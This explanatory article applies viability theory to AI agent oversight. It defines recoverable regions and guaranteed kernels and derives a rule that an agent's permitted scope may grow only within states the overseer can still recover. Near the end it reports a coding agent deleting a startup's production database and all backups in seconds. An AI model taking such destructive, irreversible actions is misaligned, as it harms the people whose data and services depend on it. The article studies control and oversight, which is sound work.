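# Expanding the autonomy of AI agents only within provably recoverable regions

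## What does it mean for an agent's situation to be recoverable?

Viability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies systems that must stay within limits as they change. A fishing fleet must leave enough fish to breed, an aircraft must land without stalling, and a pension fund must be able to pay what it owes. Mathematicians try to sort each system's possible situations into those from which someone can still keep it within its limits and those from which nobody can. Researchers have recently begun to apply this kind of sorting to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or paying bills. Most of these agents run on a large language model.

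Whoever deploys an agent has to decide what it may do without asking. Suppose an agent has had permission for three months to read a company's files and draft changes to them, nothing has gone wrong, and the company is now deciding whether to let it make the changes itself. The good record is some evidence about the agent, but it is much weaker evidence about the situations the new permission leads to, because the agent has never been in them. Even for the three months it covers, the record doesn't show that the situation stayed recoverable, because a situation can become unrecoverable well before anything goes wrong.

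### A car that has not crashed yet

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) straight towards a wall. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s each second, a deceleration of 5 m/s². At full braking, the car stops in four seconds. Its average speed over that time is 10 m/s, so it travels 40 m. In general, a car with speed v and maximum deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 20²/(2×5) = 40 m.

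Now suppose the car is 30 m from the wall. It is undamaged, but even if the driver brakes as hard as the car allows, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. The driver's last chance to stop in time was half a second earlier, when the car was 40 m away. A monitor that looks for damage finds none at 40 m, 30 m or even 1 m. Looking more often doesn't help, because the monitor doesn't check whether the car can still stop in time.

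Roboticists call the car's predicament an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever path it follows. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that telling a controller to avoid failure at each step isn't enough, because it may reach a state where failure can no longer be avoided. Distance to the obstacle is a poor guide by itself. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, lists other factors that matter, including the robot's speed and orientation, how far it can see, and how the obstacles move.

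A good track record under one speed cap doesn't show that a higher cap is safe. Suppose the driver travels in fog, with 25 m of visibility and a cap of 10 m/s. The car can stop within 10 m at that speed, so the driver can stop 15 m short of any wall that appears and may go years without a crash. Someone then doubles the cap as a reward. Stopping from the new top speed takes 40 m, so a driver at full speed will hit the first wall that appears, even though neither the driver nor the brakes have changed. The highest speed at which the car can stop within 25 m is just under 16 m/s. That limit depends on the brakes and the visibility, and no number of safe years at 10 m/s would have revealed it.

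### The terms, read off the car

The *state* is everything about the agent's environment that affects what can happen next. For the car, distance and speed are enough. Both are needed because 30 m is more than enough to stop from 10 m/s but too little from 20 m/s. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tutorial on training systems by reward under constraints, sets up emergency braking in the same way, with acceleration as the action.

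For a software agent, the state is far larger. It includes files, running jobs, passwords, and what people have read and done in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives two examples. An agent can delete a public message, but people who read it may still know what it said. An agent can also restore an old copy of a file and erase a colleague's later work. In both cases, the part the agent touched looks restored, but the state as a whole is different.

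The *dynamics* are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and the actions of everyone involved. For the car, these are simple laws of mechanics. The *constraint set* is the set of acceptable states, here those in which the car has not struck the wall. Rolling to a halt with the bumper just touching the wall also counts as acceptable. Somebody has to choose the constraint set, because it can't be derived from the mathematics.

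The *home set* contains the known good states that the system should be able to return to. For a software agent, it might be the last version of a program that passed its tests. Suppose the car now has no reverse gear and there is a garage door 100 m before the wall. Its home set is the single state of standing still at the door.

An agent's *permitted scope* is the set of actions it may take in each state without asking. A sensible scope varies by state, letting the car accelerate at 500 m but not at 50 m. The *overseer* is the person or trusted program that can restore the system, halt the agent or narrow its scope, like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal.

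### Staying within limits and getting back

The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which some choice of actions keeps the system in the constraint set forever. The car is in the kernel if it is at least 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s, or 90 m at 30 m/s. Stopping in time is enough to satisfy "forever" because a stopped car can stay where it is.

The *capture basin* of a target is the set of states from which some choice of actions reaches the target in finite time without leaving the constraint set on the way. If the target is the garage, the car must be able to stop before it passes the door, because it can't reverse. At 20 m/s, it therefore has to be at least 100 + 40 = 140 m from the wall.

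People use the word "safe" for all three of the properties in this table, which shows the car at 20 m/s:

| Distance from the wall | Acceptable now | Able to remain acceptable | Able to return home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | yes | yes | yes |
| 60 m | yes | yes | no |
| 30 m | yes | no | no |

People tend to overlook the car at 60 m. It can brake, stop 20 m short of the wall and stay there undamaged indefinitely, but it can never return to its garage. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016), written with the Earth's climate and economy in mind, illustrates the same distinction with a boat on a river that has sunny and dark stretches. In a "shelter", the boat stays in the sun without any rowing. In a "glade", the current would carry it into the dark, but the crew can row to a shelter without leaving the sun.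 In a "backwater", the crew can stay in the sun only by rowing repeatedly, and no route leads to a shelter.

The backwater is a bad place to leave an agent's environment because an overseer must keep intervening indefinitely to prevent unacceptable outcomes. A home set made of shelters does not require this constant intervention.

The river also has "lakes", where the crew can either stay in the sun by rowing or pass through the dark to reach a shelter. A software team is in a lake when its database runs poorly with a damaged index, the only way to repair it is to take the database offline, and the constraint set requires the database to stay online. Heitzig and colleagues treat this as a real dilemma and don't try to resolve it by calculation. Lakes are also why the definition of the capture basin includes the words "without leaving the constraint set". The crew can reach home from a lake,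 but only by leaving the constraint set, so the lake is outside the basin.

A system that can reach a target can normally also remain in acceptable states, provided it can stay in the target once it arrives. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) show in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management* that the capture basin (the states from which the system can acceptably reach the target) lies inside the viability kernel (the states from which it can remain acceptable forever) if the system can remain in the target forever from every state in it. For a car, a garage meets this condition, but a parking space on a level crossing doesn't, because the car can't safely stay there.

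*AI Harness* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, between states where an agent can keep operating indefinitely and states where it is also certain to reach a verified goal within some fixed number of steps. It finds that a state can have the first property without the second. The goal is a finished task rather than a known good state, but the reasoning is the same as for the car at 60 m.

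### Recoverable by whom?

Both ideas depend on the phrase "some choice of actions". A state is in the viability kernel if a way out exists, whether or not the agent would take it. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with robots controlled by a trained neural network that they could not change. They describe "safe dead ends", moves that pass every check on the next step but leave the network no chance of finishing its task safely, even though a different controller might still succeed from the same spot. Their remedy scores a few candidate moves by the futures that each leaves open. It cut the average safety cost in all six test settings, by between 1.9% and 57.5%, with little loss in completed tasks.

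An AI agent shares control with an overseer that can step in, usually with some delay. The agent's deployer would rather not have to assume that the agent acts well. In the earlier example of the car at 20 m/s, suppose that the overseer's brake works only after a one-second delay. During that second, the agent can do anything within its permitted scope. After that, only the overseer controls the car.

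If the scope allows the agent only to hold its speed or slow down, the car covers at most 20 m in that second and then needs up to 40 m to stop, so the overseer can prevent a crash from 60 m or more. If the agent may also accelerate at 2 m/s², then in the worst case the car covers 21 m, reaches 22 m/s and needs another 48.4 m to stop, for a total of 69.4 m. At 65 m, the overseer can therefore guarantee that the car will not crash under the narrower scope but not under the wider one, even if the agent never actually accelerates.

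The *guaranteed kernel* is the set of all states from which the overseer can keep the system in the constraint set whatever the agent does within its scope. The *recoverable region* is the set of all states from which the overseer can bring the system home without leaving the constraint set, again whatever the agent does within its scope. For the car, with an overseer who can also roll it gently up to the garage door, the region begins 100 m further out, at 160 m under the narrower scope and 169.4 m under the wider. If the overseer's powers stay the same, a wider scope can shrink the recoverable region or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. Before widening the scope, a deployer therefore has to check that the state lies in the region that will remain afterwards.

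"Recoverability" has another meaning in recent writing on agents. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, use it for a system's ability to choose, after an interruption or failure, which saved version to resume from and what to do next, or to refuse to continue. In their example, an agent has a saved copy of an approved document and a newer version that failed a check, and the right choice may be the older one. The recoverable region instead depends on what would still be possible if something went wrong, so a deployer can ask about it before anything does.

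### Where the theory comes from

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and colleagues developed viability theory from 1976 on. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) write in *Viability Theory* that it began as an attempt to express mathematically the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. "Chance" came to mean that a system in a given state may evolve in more than one way, and "necessity" that it must meet its constraints at every instant. They call their method an inverse approach because they choose a property and look for the starting points from which the system can have it, rather than following the system forward from each starting point.

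Aubin (1982), in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, contrasted the new theory with optimal control, the study of how to steer a system to minimize a chosen quantity. Optimal control assumes a decision maker who knows enough about the future to evaluate each course and who chooses one at the start. Viability theory assumes less, because it only rules out courses that violate a constraint. Aubin had in mind economies and living things, which can rarely be forecast well.

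Aubin saw two ways to save a system that has reached the edge of its constraint set and is heading outwards. One is to find a different control that turns it back, and the other is to enlarge the constraint set, which for the car would mean moving the wall. Deployers of agents can always enlarge the set by deciding to tolerate more, but that is different from widening an agent's scope and needs its own justification. In 1982 Aubin thought the theory too young for engineering, but the 2011 book includes computed safety envelopes for landing aircraft and routes for a small autonomous submarine.

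*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) is the most direct application of Aubin's viability kernel to AI agents so far. It starts from the premise that an agent can stay within its permissions at every step and still become unsafe. For example, one transfer of $4,800 is ordinary, but five in a row to the same account may be a way of avoiding a reporting threshold. The paper's controller can tighten an agent's limits or shut the agent down, but it can never loosen the limits, so it offers no rule for granting more scope. The state it tracks consists mainly of statistics about the agent's behaviour, such as how far its tool calls have drifted from their usual pattern, and these can look healthy even when nobody could restore lost files.

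Marín and Chaudhary's early warning also calls for some caution, because it fits a straight line to a combined health score that can stay positive after the agent has crossed one of its limits. They call the forecast conservative, but it errs by warning too late, and they rely on separate checks of each limit to catch what it misses. They have published the framework and code but have left measurements for later.

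In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) apply control engineering to a closely related problem. They put a *shield* around a language-model agent, a filter that lets it execute only the actions permitted in the current state. Halting and handing over to a human is always permitted. They assume that halting is safe from every state in which no irreversible harm has yet occurred. Under that assumption, no state is like that of the car at 30 m, because from any acceptable state the agent can remain acceptable by stopping. The remaining question is how likely it is to do harm before it stops. The assumption seems fair for much office software, since an agent that makes no more calls mostly has no more effects. It fails when something the agent started continues without it, such as a deletion scheduled for midnight or an email on which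 a customer is about to act.

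## Why is there a largest set of viable states?

For the car, we could identify the recoverable states using a formula for stopping distance. Most systems, such as a half-finished database migration, have no such formula. Viability theory provides definitions that apply to any system and a procedure for finding the sets they describe.

### The two sets, written out

Write x(t) for the state at time t. For the car, x is a pair of numbers, the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The letter u stands for the control, here the acceleration, and U(x) for the set of controls available in state x. The dynamics are

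x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) in U(x(t)).

Here x′(t) is the velocity of the state, the rate at which each of its numbers changes, and f gives this velocity for each state and control. For the car, d′ = −v and v′ = u, where u can be anything from −5 m/s² (full braking) to 2 m/s². A *solution* from x₀ is a course that starts at x₀ and obeys the dynamics under some choice of controls.

Let K be the constraint set and C a target inside it. The car's K contains every state with d ≥ 0 and, because the car has no reverse gear, v ≥ 0. Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, defines the two sets as follows:

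- The viability kernel, Viab(K), contains each x₀ in K from which at least one solution has x(t) in K for every t ≥ 0.
- The capture basin, Capt(K, C), contains each x₀ in K from which at least one solution reaches C at some finite time T, with x(t) in K for every t from 0 to T.

The second definition puts no condition on what happens after T, so the solution may leave K once it has reached the target, as *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes* points out. A target can therefore have a capture basin even if it is unsafe to stay there, as with a parking space on a level crossing.

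Software changes in steps, so for a system with finitely many states, Φ replaces f, where Φ(s) is the set of states the system can reach from s in one step. A course is then a sequence of states in which each state after the first belongs to Φ of the one before. Both definitions still apply, with steps in place of time. They assume that whoever picks the action also determines the outcome. An uncooperative agent requires stricter sets, which the next section covers.

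### Why viable sets add up

A set D is viable if, from every state in D, some solution stays in D forever. Given any collection of viable subsets of K, each state in their union belongs to at least one of them, say D. Some solution from that state stays in D forever, and therefore in the union, so the union is viable too.

The argument works for infinitely many sets, so it also works for all the viable subsets of K at once. Their union is viable and lies in K, and it is the largest viable subset of K because it contains all the others.

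The largest viable subset of K is the kernel, Viab(K). Every state in a viable subset of K has a solution that stays in K forever, so Viab(K) contains the whole subset. Viab(K) is also viable itself. Each state in it has a solution that stays in K forever, and from any point on that solution, the rest also stays in K forever. Every such point therefore belongs to Viab(K), so the solution never leaves it. *Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems*, a later chapter of the same book, proves this without assuming smoothness. The proof requires only that one can restart a solution from any point on it and join two solutions where they meet.

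A system that stays acceptable forever therefore always stays in the kernel. Leaving the kernel, even briefly, eventually leads to a violation.

The intersection of two viable sets, unlike their union, may not be viable. Suppose the state s leads only to a or to b, and the system can stay in either. Then {s, a} and {s, b} are both viable, but their intersection {s} isn't, because the system has to leave s at once. So although K has a largest viable subset, there may be no single smallest viable set containing a given state.

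Two teams that have each verified a viable region of the same system can therefore merge their results without rechecking them, if both assumed the same dynamics and controls. Similarly, *The method of characteristics revisited* notes that the capture basin of a union of targets is the union of their capture basins, so a team that adds a second backup only needs to compute the new backup's basin.

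The largest viable set can be empty. If a stuck throttle keeps the car from going slower than 5 m/s, the car will hit the wall no matter how far away it starts. Aubin calls such a constraint set a *repeller*.

### Deleting states and adding states

For example, a team is updating a service and its database, and the system has seven possible states. Only state 7 is unacceptable, so the set of acceptable states is K = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The home set is {1}.

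| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested version running, with a complete backup | 1, 2 |
| 2 | Update installed, database still in the old format | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | Database in the new format, backup still there | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | Backup gone, service running with daily repairs | 4, 5 |
| 5 | A job that nobody can stop is filling the disk | 6 |
| 6 | Disk almost full | 7 |
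| 7 | Outage | 7 |

We can find the kernel by starting with all of K and repeatedly deleting every state that has no next state among the states that remain. In symbols, K₀ = K, and Kₙ₊₁ consists of the states in Kₙ with at least one next state in Kₙ.

The first pass deletes state 6, which leads only to the outage. It keeps state 5, which can lead to state 6, because state 6 was still in the set when the pass began. The second pass deletes state 5 because state 6 is gone. The third pass deletes nothing, so the kernel is {1, 2, 3, 4}.

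This procedure never deletes a state that belongs to a viable set. Each state in such a set has a next state in the same set, so none of them can be deleted first. The procedure must stop, because each pass before the last removes at least one state. When it stops, every remaining state has a remaining next state, so the system can move among them forever. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses a similar procedure to test whether simulated agents can persist, and backs its fixed-point property with a lemma in the proof checker Lean. That version is stricter, since an action counts only if all its possible outcomes stay inside the set.

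We can find the capture basin by working in the other direction, starting with the target and repeatedly adding every state in K that can step into the set built so far. Here the target is state 1, home. The first pass adds state 2 and the second adds state 3. The third adds nothing, because state 4 can lead only to itself or to state 5. The basin is therefore {1, 2, 3}.

A *fixed point* of a rule is a set that the rule leaves unchanged. The deletion rule has several, including the empty set and the set {4}, which is unchanged because state 4 can follow itself. The kernel is the greatest fixed point, which is why the procedure has to start from the whole of K.

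The capture basin is the *least* fixed point of the adding rule. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} is also a fixed point, but state 4 belongs to it only because state 4 can step to itself. Repeating that step keeps the system in an acceptable state forever, but it never brings the system home, which requires a finite path.

With infinitely many states, the deletions may never end. In one of Aubin's examples, K is the interval from 0 to 1, and a point x can move to 3x or to 3(1 − x). The first pass deletes the middle third, because both moves from there leave the interval. Each later pass deletes the middle third of every remaining piece. The points that survive every pass form the Cantor set, which has infinitely many points but zero total length. Almost any rounding error would put the system outside such a kernel.

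### The test at the boundary

In continuous time there is no next state to check, so the test uses velocities. Let F(x) be the set of all velocities f(x, u) that the available controls can produce in state x. The *contingent cone* T_K(x), an idea of the mathematician Georges Bouligand from the early 1930s, is the set of directions that point into K or along its edge. Formally, v belongs to it if

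lim inf (as h → 0⁺) of distance(x + hv, K) / h = 0.

In words, there are arbitrarily short steps hv that miss K by a distance that is negligible compared with h.

Aubin (1991) proves the viability theorem in *Viability Theorems for Differential Inclusions*. Under the conditions below, K is viable exactly when F(x) and T_K(x) share at least one velocity at every x in K. Only the boundary needs checking, because in the interior every direction is allowed.

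The car's K fails this test. At the wall with v > 0, the distance is falling whatever the driver does, so every available velocity points out of K. The smaller set d ≥ v²/10, which leaves the car room to stop, passes. At the boundary point where d = 40 m and v = 20 m/s, full braking makes the distance to the wall and the stopping distance v²/10 both fall at 20 m/s, so the state moves along the boundary. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², the stopping distance falls at only 16 m/s, and the state leaves the set. Full braking is the only control that works at this point, but the test requires only one.

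The theorem requires K to be closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. F must be a *Marchaud map*, named after the mathematician André Marchaud, which comes to three conditions in addition to there being at least one velocity in every state of K:

- The graph of F is closed. If states xₙ approach x, and velocities available at xₙ approach v, then v is available at x.
- Each F(x) is convex, so any mixture of two available velocities is also available.
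- Growth is at most linear. For some constant c, no velocity in F(x) is larger than c(‖x‖ + 1), where ‖x‖ is the size of x.

The car meets all of these, but the test can mislead for systems that don't. Suppose the constraint d ≥ 0 becomes d > 0, so that K no longer includes the wall itself. Every state in K now passes the test, because for an instant the car has room to move in every direction. That includes states from which a crash is certain, such as being 1 m from the wall at 20 m/s.

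Without convexity, a point can pass the test and still have no solution starting from it. In one of Aubin's counterexamples, K is the interval from −1 to 1. The velocity is −1 to the right of zero and +1 to the left, and at zero the system can choose either. Every point passes the test, but no solution can start at zero. If the system moves right, the dynamics push it left at once, and the reverse happens if it moves left. Standing still would solve the problem, but a velocity of 0 isn't available. Adding all the velocities between −1 and +1 at zero makes F(0) convex and makes a solution possible. Removing −1 from the original pair also makes F(0) convex, but the graph is then no longer closed, and there is still no solution from zero.

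Without the growth condition, the state can go to infinity in finite time. Under x′ = x², a system that starts at 1 follows x(t) = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The state stays in the set x ≥ 0 until then, but it can't stay there forever because the solution ends at t = 1. If K is bounded, a state that stays in K can't go to infinity.

The union argument produces a largest viable set but doesn't show that this set is closed, as the theorem requires, because an infinite union of closed sets may lack some of its boundary. Under the same conditions, Aubin shows that adding the missing boundary points to a viable set leaves it viable. If the kernel of a closed set K were missing any of its boundary points, adding them would give a larger viable set within K, but the kernel is already the largest, so it must be closed. In *Smallest Lyapunov Functions of Differential Inclusions*,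 Aubin (1988) had instead defined the kernel as the largest closed set that passes the velocity test, then proved that it consists of the states with a viable solution.

Systems that move in steps need none of these conditions. A set is viable if every state in it has a successor that is also in the set, which Aubin calls a tautology. For a software agent modelled in steps, the hard part is listing the states and their successors correctly.

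### Which actions keep a state viable, and how long the others have

The *regulation map* lists, for each viable state, the actions that keep it viable. In a system with steps, these are the actions whose next state lies in the kernel. For the database team, the map at state 3 lists going back to state 2, staying put and moving on to state 4, but not moving to state 5. At state 4, it lists only staying put.

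Aubin proves that a discrete-time system stays viable under any controller that always picks an action from this map's list for the current state. He also proves that the list is as long as possible, because any action missing from it leads out of the kernel. A cautious team can therefore remove actions from the list, as long as at least one remains in every state.

In continuous time, the map contains the controls whose velocity points into or along the kernel. For the moving car, the allowed controls range from full braking to full acceleration while there is room to spare, then shrink abruptly to full braking alone at the boundary. This abrupt change causes mathematical trouble, and Aubin cautions that the guarantee for controllers that pick freely among the allowed controls doesn't always carry over to continuous time.

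The *exit function* gives the longest time that any solution from a state can remain in K. The kernel consists of the states where it is infinite. For a car at 20 m/s, full braking postpones the crash for as long as possible:

| Distance from the wall | Longest time before a crash |
|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.0 s |
| 39 m | 3.4 s |
| 39.9 m | 3.8 s |
| 40 m | no crash |

The exit time approaches 4 seconds as the distance approaches 40 m, and at 40 m it jumps to infinity. A simulation that ends after 3.5 seconds would show no crash from either 39.9 m or 40 m. More generally, Aubin points out that a computer can follow a course for only finitely many steps, which can't establish that the course stays acceptable forever. The deletion procedure avoids this problem for finite systems because it removes states instead of following courses.

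The capture basin has a counterpart to the exit function, the *minimal time function*, which gives the shortest time in which a solution can reach the target without leaving K. *Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems* shows that the basin consists of the states where this time is finite. In the database example, the two iterations have already produced both functions:

| State | Most steps before an outage | Fewest steps home |
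|---|---|---|
| 1 | no outage | 0 |
| 2 | no outage | 1 |
| 3 | no outage | 2 |
| 4 | no outage | no way home |
| 5 | 2 | no way home |
| 6 | 1 | no way home |

The middle column gives the pass that deleted each doomed state, and the last column gives the pass that added each state to the basin. To get home, the team should choose a move at each step that lowers the number in the last column. Following the regulation map alone doesn't guarantee that the team gets home, because the map allows it to wait in state 3 forever or to give up its backup and move to state 4.

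### When being able to get home implies being able to stay acceptable

Kittel and colleagues state that if the system can stay in a target forever, the target's capture basin lies inside the viability kernel. Joining two solutions proves this. From any state in the basin, one solution reaches the target without leaving K, and from there another stays in the target, and so in K, forever. The same proof works under the weaker condition that every target state lies in the viability kernel of K. The system may then leave the target again, provided that it can stay in K.

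The reverse inclusion fails at state 4, which is viable but has no way home. A formula in *Viability and Capturability* shows where such states come from. If every target state is viable, then

Viab(K) = Viab(K∖C) ∪ Capt(K, C),

where K∖C is the constraint set without the target. So a viable state can either get home, or stay acceptable forever without ever going home, or do both. If there is no way to avoid home forever within the constraints, Viab(K∖C) is empty and every viable state can get home.

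A deployer can sometimes make the kernel and the capture basin equal by choosing a stricter constraint set. If the database team decides that running without a backup is unacceptable, state 4 drops out of K and the kernel shrinks to {1, 2, 3}, which is also the capture basin. The system can then reach the target from every state in the kernel. But the team gives up state 4, where the service could have kept running indefinitely.

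## When may an agent's permitted scope grow?

The database team chose every move itself, so a state was viable if it had at least one good move. Suppose the team now hands the work to an agent that may make any move in the table, and nobody can step in. The agent can go from the tested version in state 1 through states 2, 3, 5 and 6 to the outage in five moves, and it can reach the outage from every other acceptable state too. The viability kernel still has four states, but nobody can guarantee the agent will stay in them.

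Suppose someone writes a tool that cancels the job filling the disk, moving the system from state 5 to state 4. If the team chooses the actions, state 5 joins the viability kernel. Adding an action never removes a state from the kernel, because whoever chooses the actions can ignore the new one. If only the agent has the tool, the team can't guarantee any more than before, because the agent may not use it. If an overseer has the tool and acts before the disk fills, the team may be able to guarantee more.

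Giving an agent another tool seems to be an improvement if the agent will use it well, and an added risk if it might not.

### A game between the agent and the overseer

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes work on a small drone that was learning to fly. It models the drone's safety as a game between a controller, which must keep the drone within its limits, and a disturbance such as wind, which can push it out. A controller that can handle the worst disturbance can also handle all milder ones.

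An AI agent can take the place of the disturbance in the game, even if it isn't hostile, because the overseer makes no assumption about which of its permitted actions it will take. Events that nobody chooses, such as a network failure, are also treated as moves on the agent's side.

For software, the game runs in rounds. The agent makes one or more calls, then the overseer checks the state and responds. Write A(s) for the set of things the agent may do in one round that starts in state s. If the agent does a and the overseer responds with u, the round ends in state g(s, a, u). The guaranteed kernel comes from a deletion procedure that starts with the constraint set, G₀ = K, and continues with

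Gₙ₊₁ = {s in Gₙ : for every a in A(s), some response u gives g(s, a, u) in Gₙ}.

The system must also stay in K during the round. The states that remain when a pass deletes nothing form the guaranteed kernel. Liniger and Lygeros (2017) set out this procedure next to the one for the viability kernel in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*. The only real difference between the two is the phrase "for every a". When the agent can do nothing, that phrase has no effect, and the guaranteed kernel is the viability kernel of a system that the overseer controls. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis* (2013) makes the same observation about a disturbance that is always zero.

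The order of moves also matters. In the formula, the overseer sees the agent's action before responding. Liniger and Lygeros mention another set, the *leadership kernel*, for a controller that must choose without seeing the disturbance's current action. A repair script that does the same thing every night, regardless of what has happened, is in that weaker position.

The recoverable region also requires a way home, so it is calculated by adding states, as the capture basin is. The calculation adds each state in K from which the overseer can, whatever the agent does, stay in K throughout the next round and end it at home or in a state added earlier.

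Each home state must pass the same test, because the agent is about to act from it. If one fails, we remove it from the home set and repeat the test with the rest. Once every remaining home state passes, the states that pass form the recoverable region. From any of them, the overseer can bring the system home, and can do so again each time the agent resumes work. The region lies inside the guaranteed kernel, because a system that keeps returning home without leaving K stays in K forever.

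### The growth rule

Let A be the agent's present scope and A′ a wider one, so that A′(s) contains everything in A(s) for every state s. Let R(A) and R(A′) be their recoverable regions. Then R(A′) lies inside R(A).

To prove this, take any state in R(A′). From there, the overseer has a plan that works whatever the agent does within A′. An agent that keeps to A also keeps to A′, so the same plan works against it, and the state is in R(A). The same argument shows that the guaranteed kernel can only shrink or stay the same as the scope grows. The proof holds only if the overseer's powers, the home set and the constraint set are the same for both scopes.

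Fisac and colleagues prove a version for continuous motion. If a controller can keep a drone inside a region under one set of disturbances, it can also do so under any smaller set. The second set needs to be smaller only at the region's boundary, because the drone can't leave without crossing it. But a software agent can go from the middle of the region to an unrecoverable state in a single call, so a deployer has to compare the scopes in every state.

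Therefore, *an agent's scope may grow from A to A′ only if the current state lies in R(A′)*. Lying in R(A) isn't enough, just as being safe under the narrower scope wasn't enough for the car at 65 m.

Outside R(A′), every plan the overseer could adopt fails against some permitted behaviour of the agent. A well-behaved agent might never behave that way, so the rule will sometimes refuse a scope that would have caused no trouble. Fisac and colleagues describe the same trade-off for drones. Allowing for very large disturbances leaves the drone little room to learn, but the guarantee may not apply to the real drone if the designer allows for too little disturbance.

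If a system fails the test, the deployer can often just wait. The overseer can still return the system to its home state under the present scope. If that state lies in R(A′), the deployer can extend the scope once the system is there.

Nesting also makes it safe to narrow the scope. A state in R(A′) lies in the recoverable region of every narrower scope, so the overseer can withdraw permissions at any time without a new calculation. A deployer planning to grant permissions in stages can also test the widest scope first, because a state that passes that test passes for all the smaller steps. However, narrowing the scope doesn't rescue a system that is already beyond recovery.

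### An illustration with a backup

In this invented example, a company's data are either intact or broken, and its backup is either present or absent. The home state is intact data with a backup. Broken data without a backup are lost for good, and this is the only unacceptable state.

The agent may have either or both of two tools. One edits the data and can break them, and the other rotates the backups and can remove the only backup. At each check, the overseer makes one repair, either restoring broken data from the backup or making a new backup from intact data. The example assumes that restoring undoes an edit completely, which real software doesn't always allow.

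The table shows which states are recoverable if the agent moves next:

| Agent's tools | Overseer checks | Intact, backup | Intact, no backup | Broken, backup | Recoverable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | at any time | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| edit | after each call | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| rotate | after each call | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| edit and rotate | after each call | yes | no | no | 1 |
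| edit and rotate | after every two calls | no | no | no | 0 |

With no tools, the agent can do no damage, and one repair brings the system home from any of the three acceptable states.

If the agent can only edit, it can break the data, but the overseer can restore them from a backup. Without a backup, one bad edit loses the data permanently. If the agent can only rotate backups, it can remove the backup, but the overseer can make a new one if the data are intact. If the data are already broken, removing the backup makes the loss permanent.

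If the agent has both tools and the overseer checks after each call, the agent can break the data or remove the backup from home, but not both, and the overseer can repair the damage before the next call. From either of the other two states, one more bad call makes recovery impossible. If the overseer checks only after every two calls, the agent can break the data and remove the backup before the check, so even home isn't recoverable.

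Someone who trusted the agent to choose harmless actions would count three recoverable states in every row.

Each tool is safe by itself if the system starts at home, no matter how often checks occur. An agent that can only edit can make a thousand calls between checks without losing the backup. Suppose one manager approves editing on that basis and another approves rotation. Both are right about the tool they examined, but with both tools the agent can destroy the data in two calls.

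Review frequency is therefore part of the grant. In the formal game, A(s) contains everything the agent can do before the next check. Waiting for two calls before checking adds new sequences to A(s), so it widens the scope just as a new tool does, and the nesting result applies.

Whether a grant satisfies the growth rule also depends on its timing. Suppose the agent can only rotate backups and has just removed the last one. The state is recoverable, but granting permission to edit then would break the rule. Once the overseer has made a new backup, the same grant satisfies the rule, provided that a check follows every call. If an agent with both tools is about to act while there is no backup, the overseer can suspend it first. That puts the system in the recoverable state shown in the first row of the table.

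The guaranteed kernel and the recoverable region are the same in every row of the example, but they differ if the overseer stops making repairs and the agent can only edit. If there is a backup at the start, the agent can never reach the unacceptable state, so two states remain in the guaranteed kernel. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) calls such a set, which needs no controller, an invariance kernel. The recoverable region is empty, because the agent can break the data and nobody will restore them.

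Something close to the case in the last row happened in April 2026. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that a single call to the hosting provider, Railway, could wipe the whole volume without confirmation.

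That call goes straight from intact data with a backup to broken data without one. A check after each call would have come too late, so only a check before the call or a delay before the deletion took effect could have protected the data. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The provider could recover data that its customer couldn't, so whether the deletion was recoverable depended on who counted as the overseer.

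### Combined grants and the capacity to review them

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe but become unsafe when combined. In its model, rules specify which capabilities together make another available, and a set is safe if it can't lead to a forbidden capability. Removing a capability from a safe set leaves it safe. The smallest example of an unsafe combination has two harmless capabilities and one rule that uses both to make a forbidden one available.

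Spera found that 42.6% of 900 tool-call sequences from public benchmarks contained a step that depended on several earlier steps together. Most of these were ordinary dependencies, like those in booking a trip, so the figure shows how common the structure is but gives little indication of how often it is dangerous.

In the model, capabilities are permanent once an agent has them, so no overseer makes repairs between calls. If editing and rotating together make data loss possible, the pair is classed as unsafe however often reviews happen. The backup example is less strict, because checks after every call keep home recoverable.

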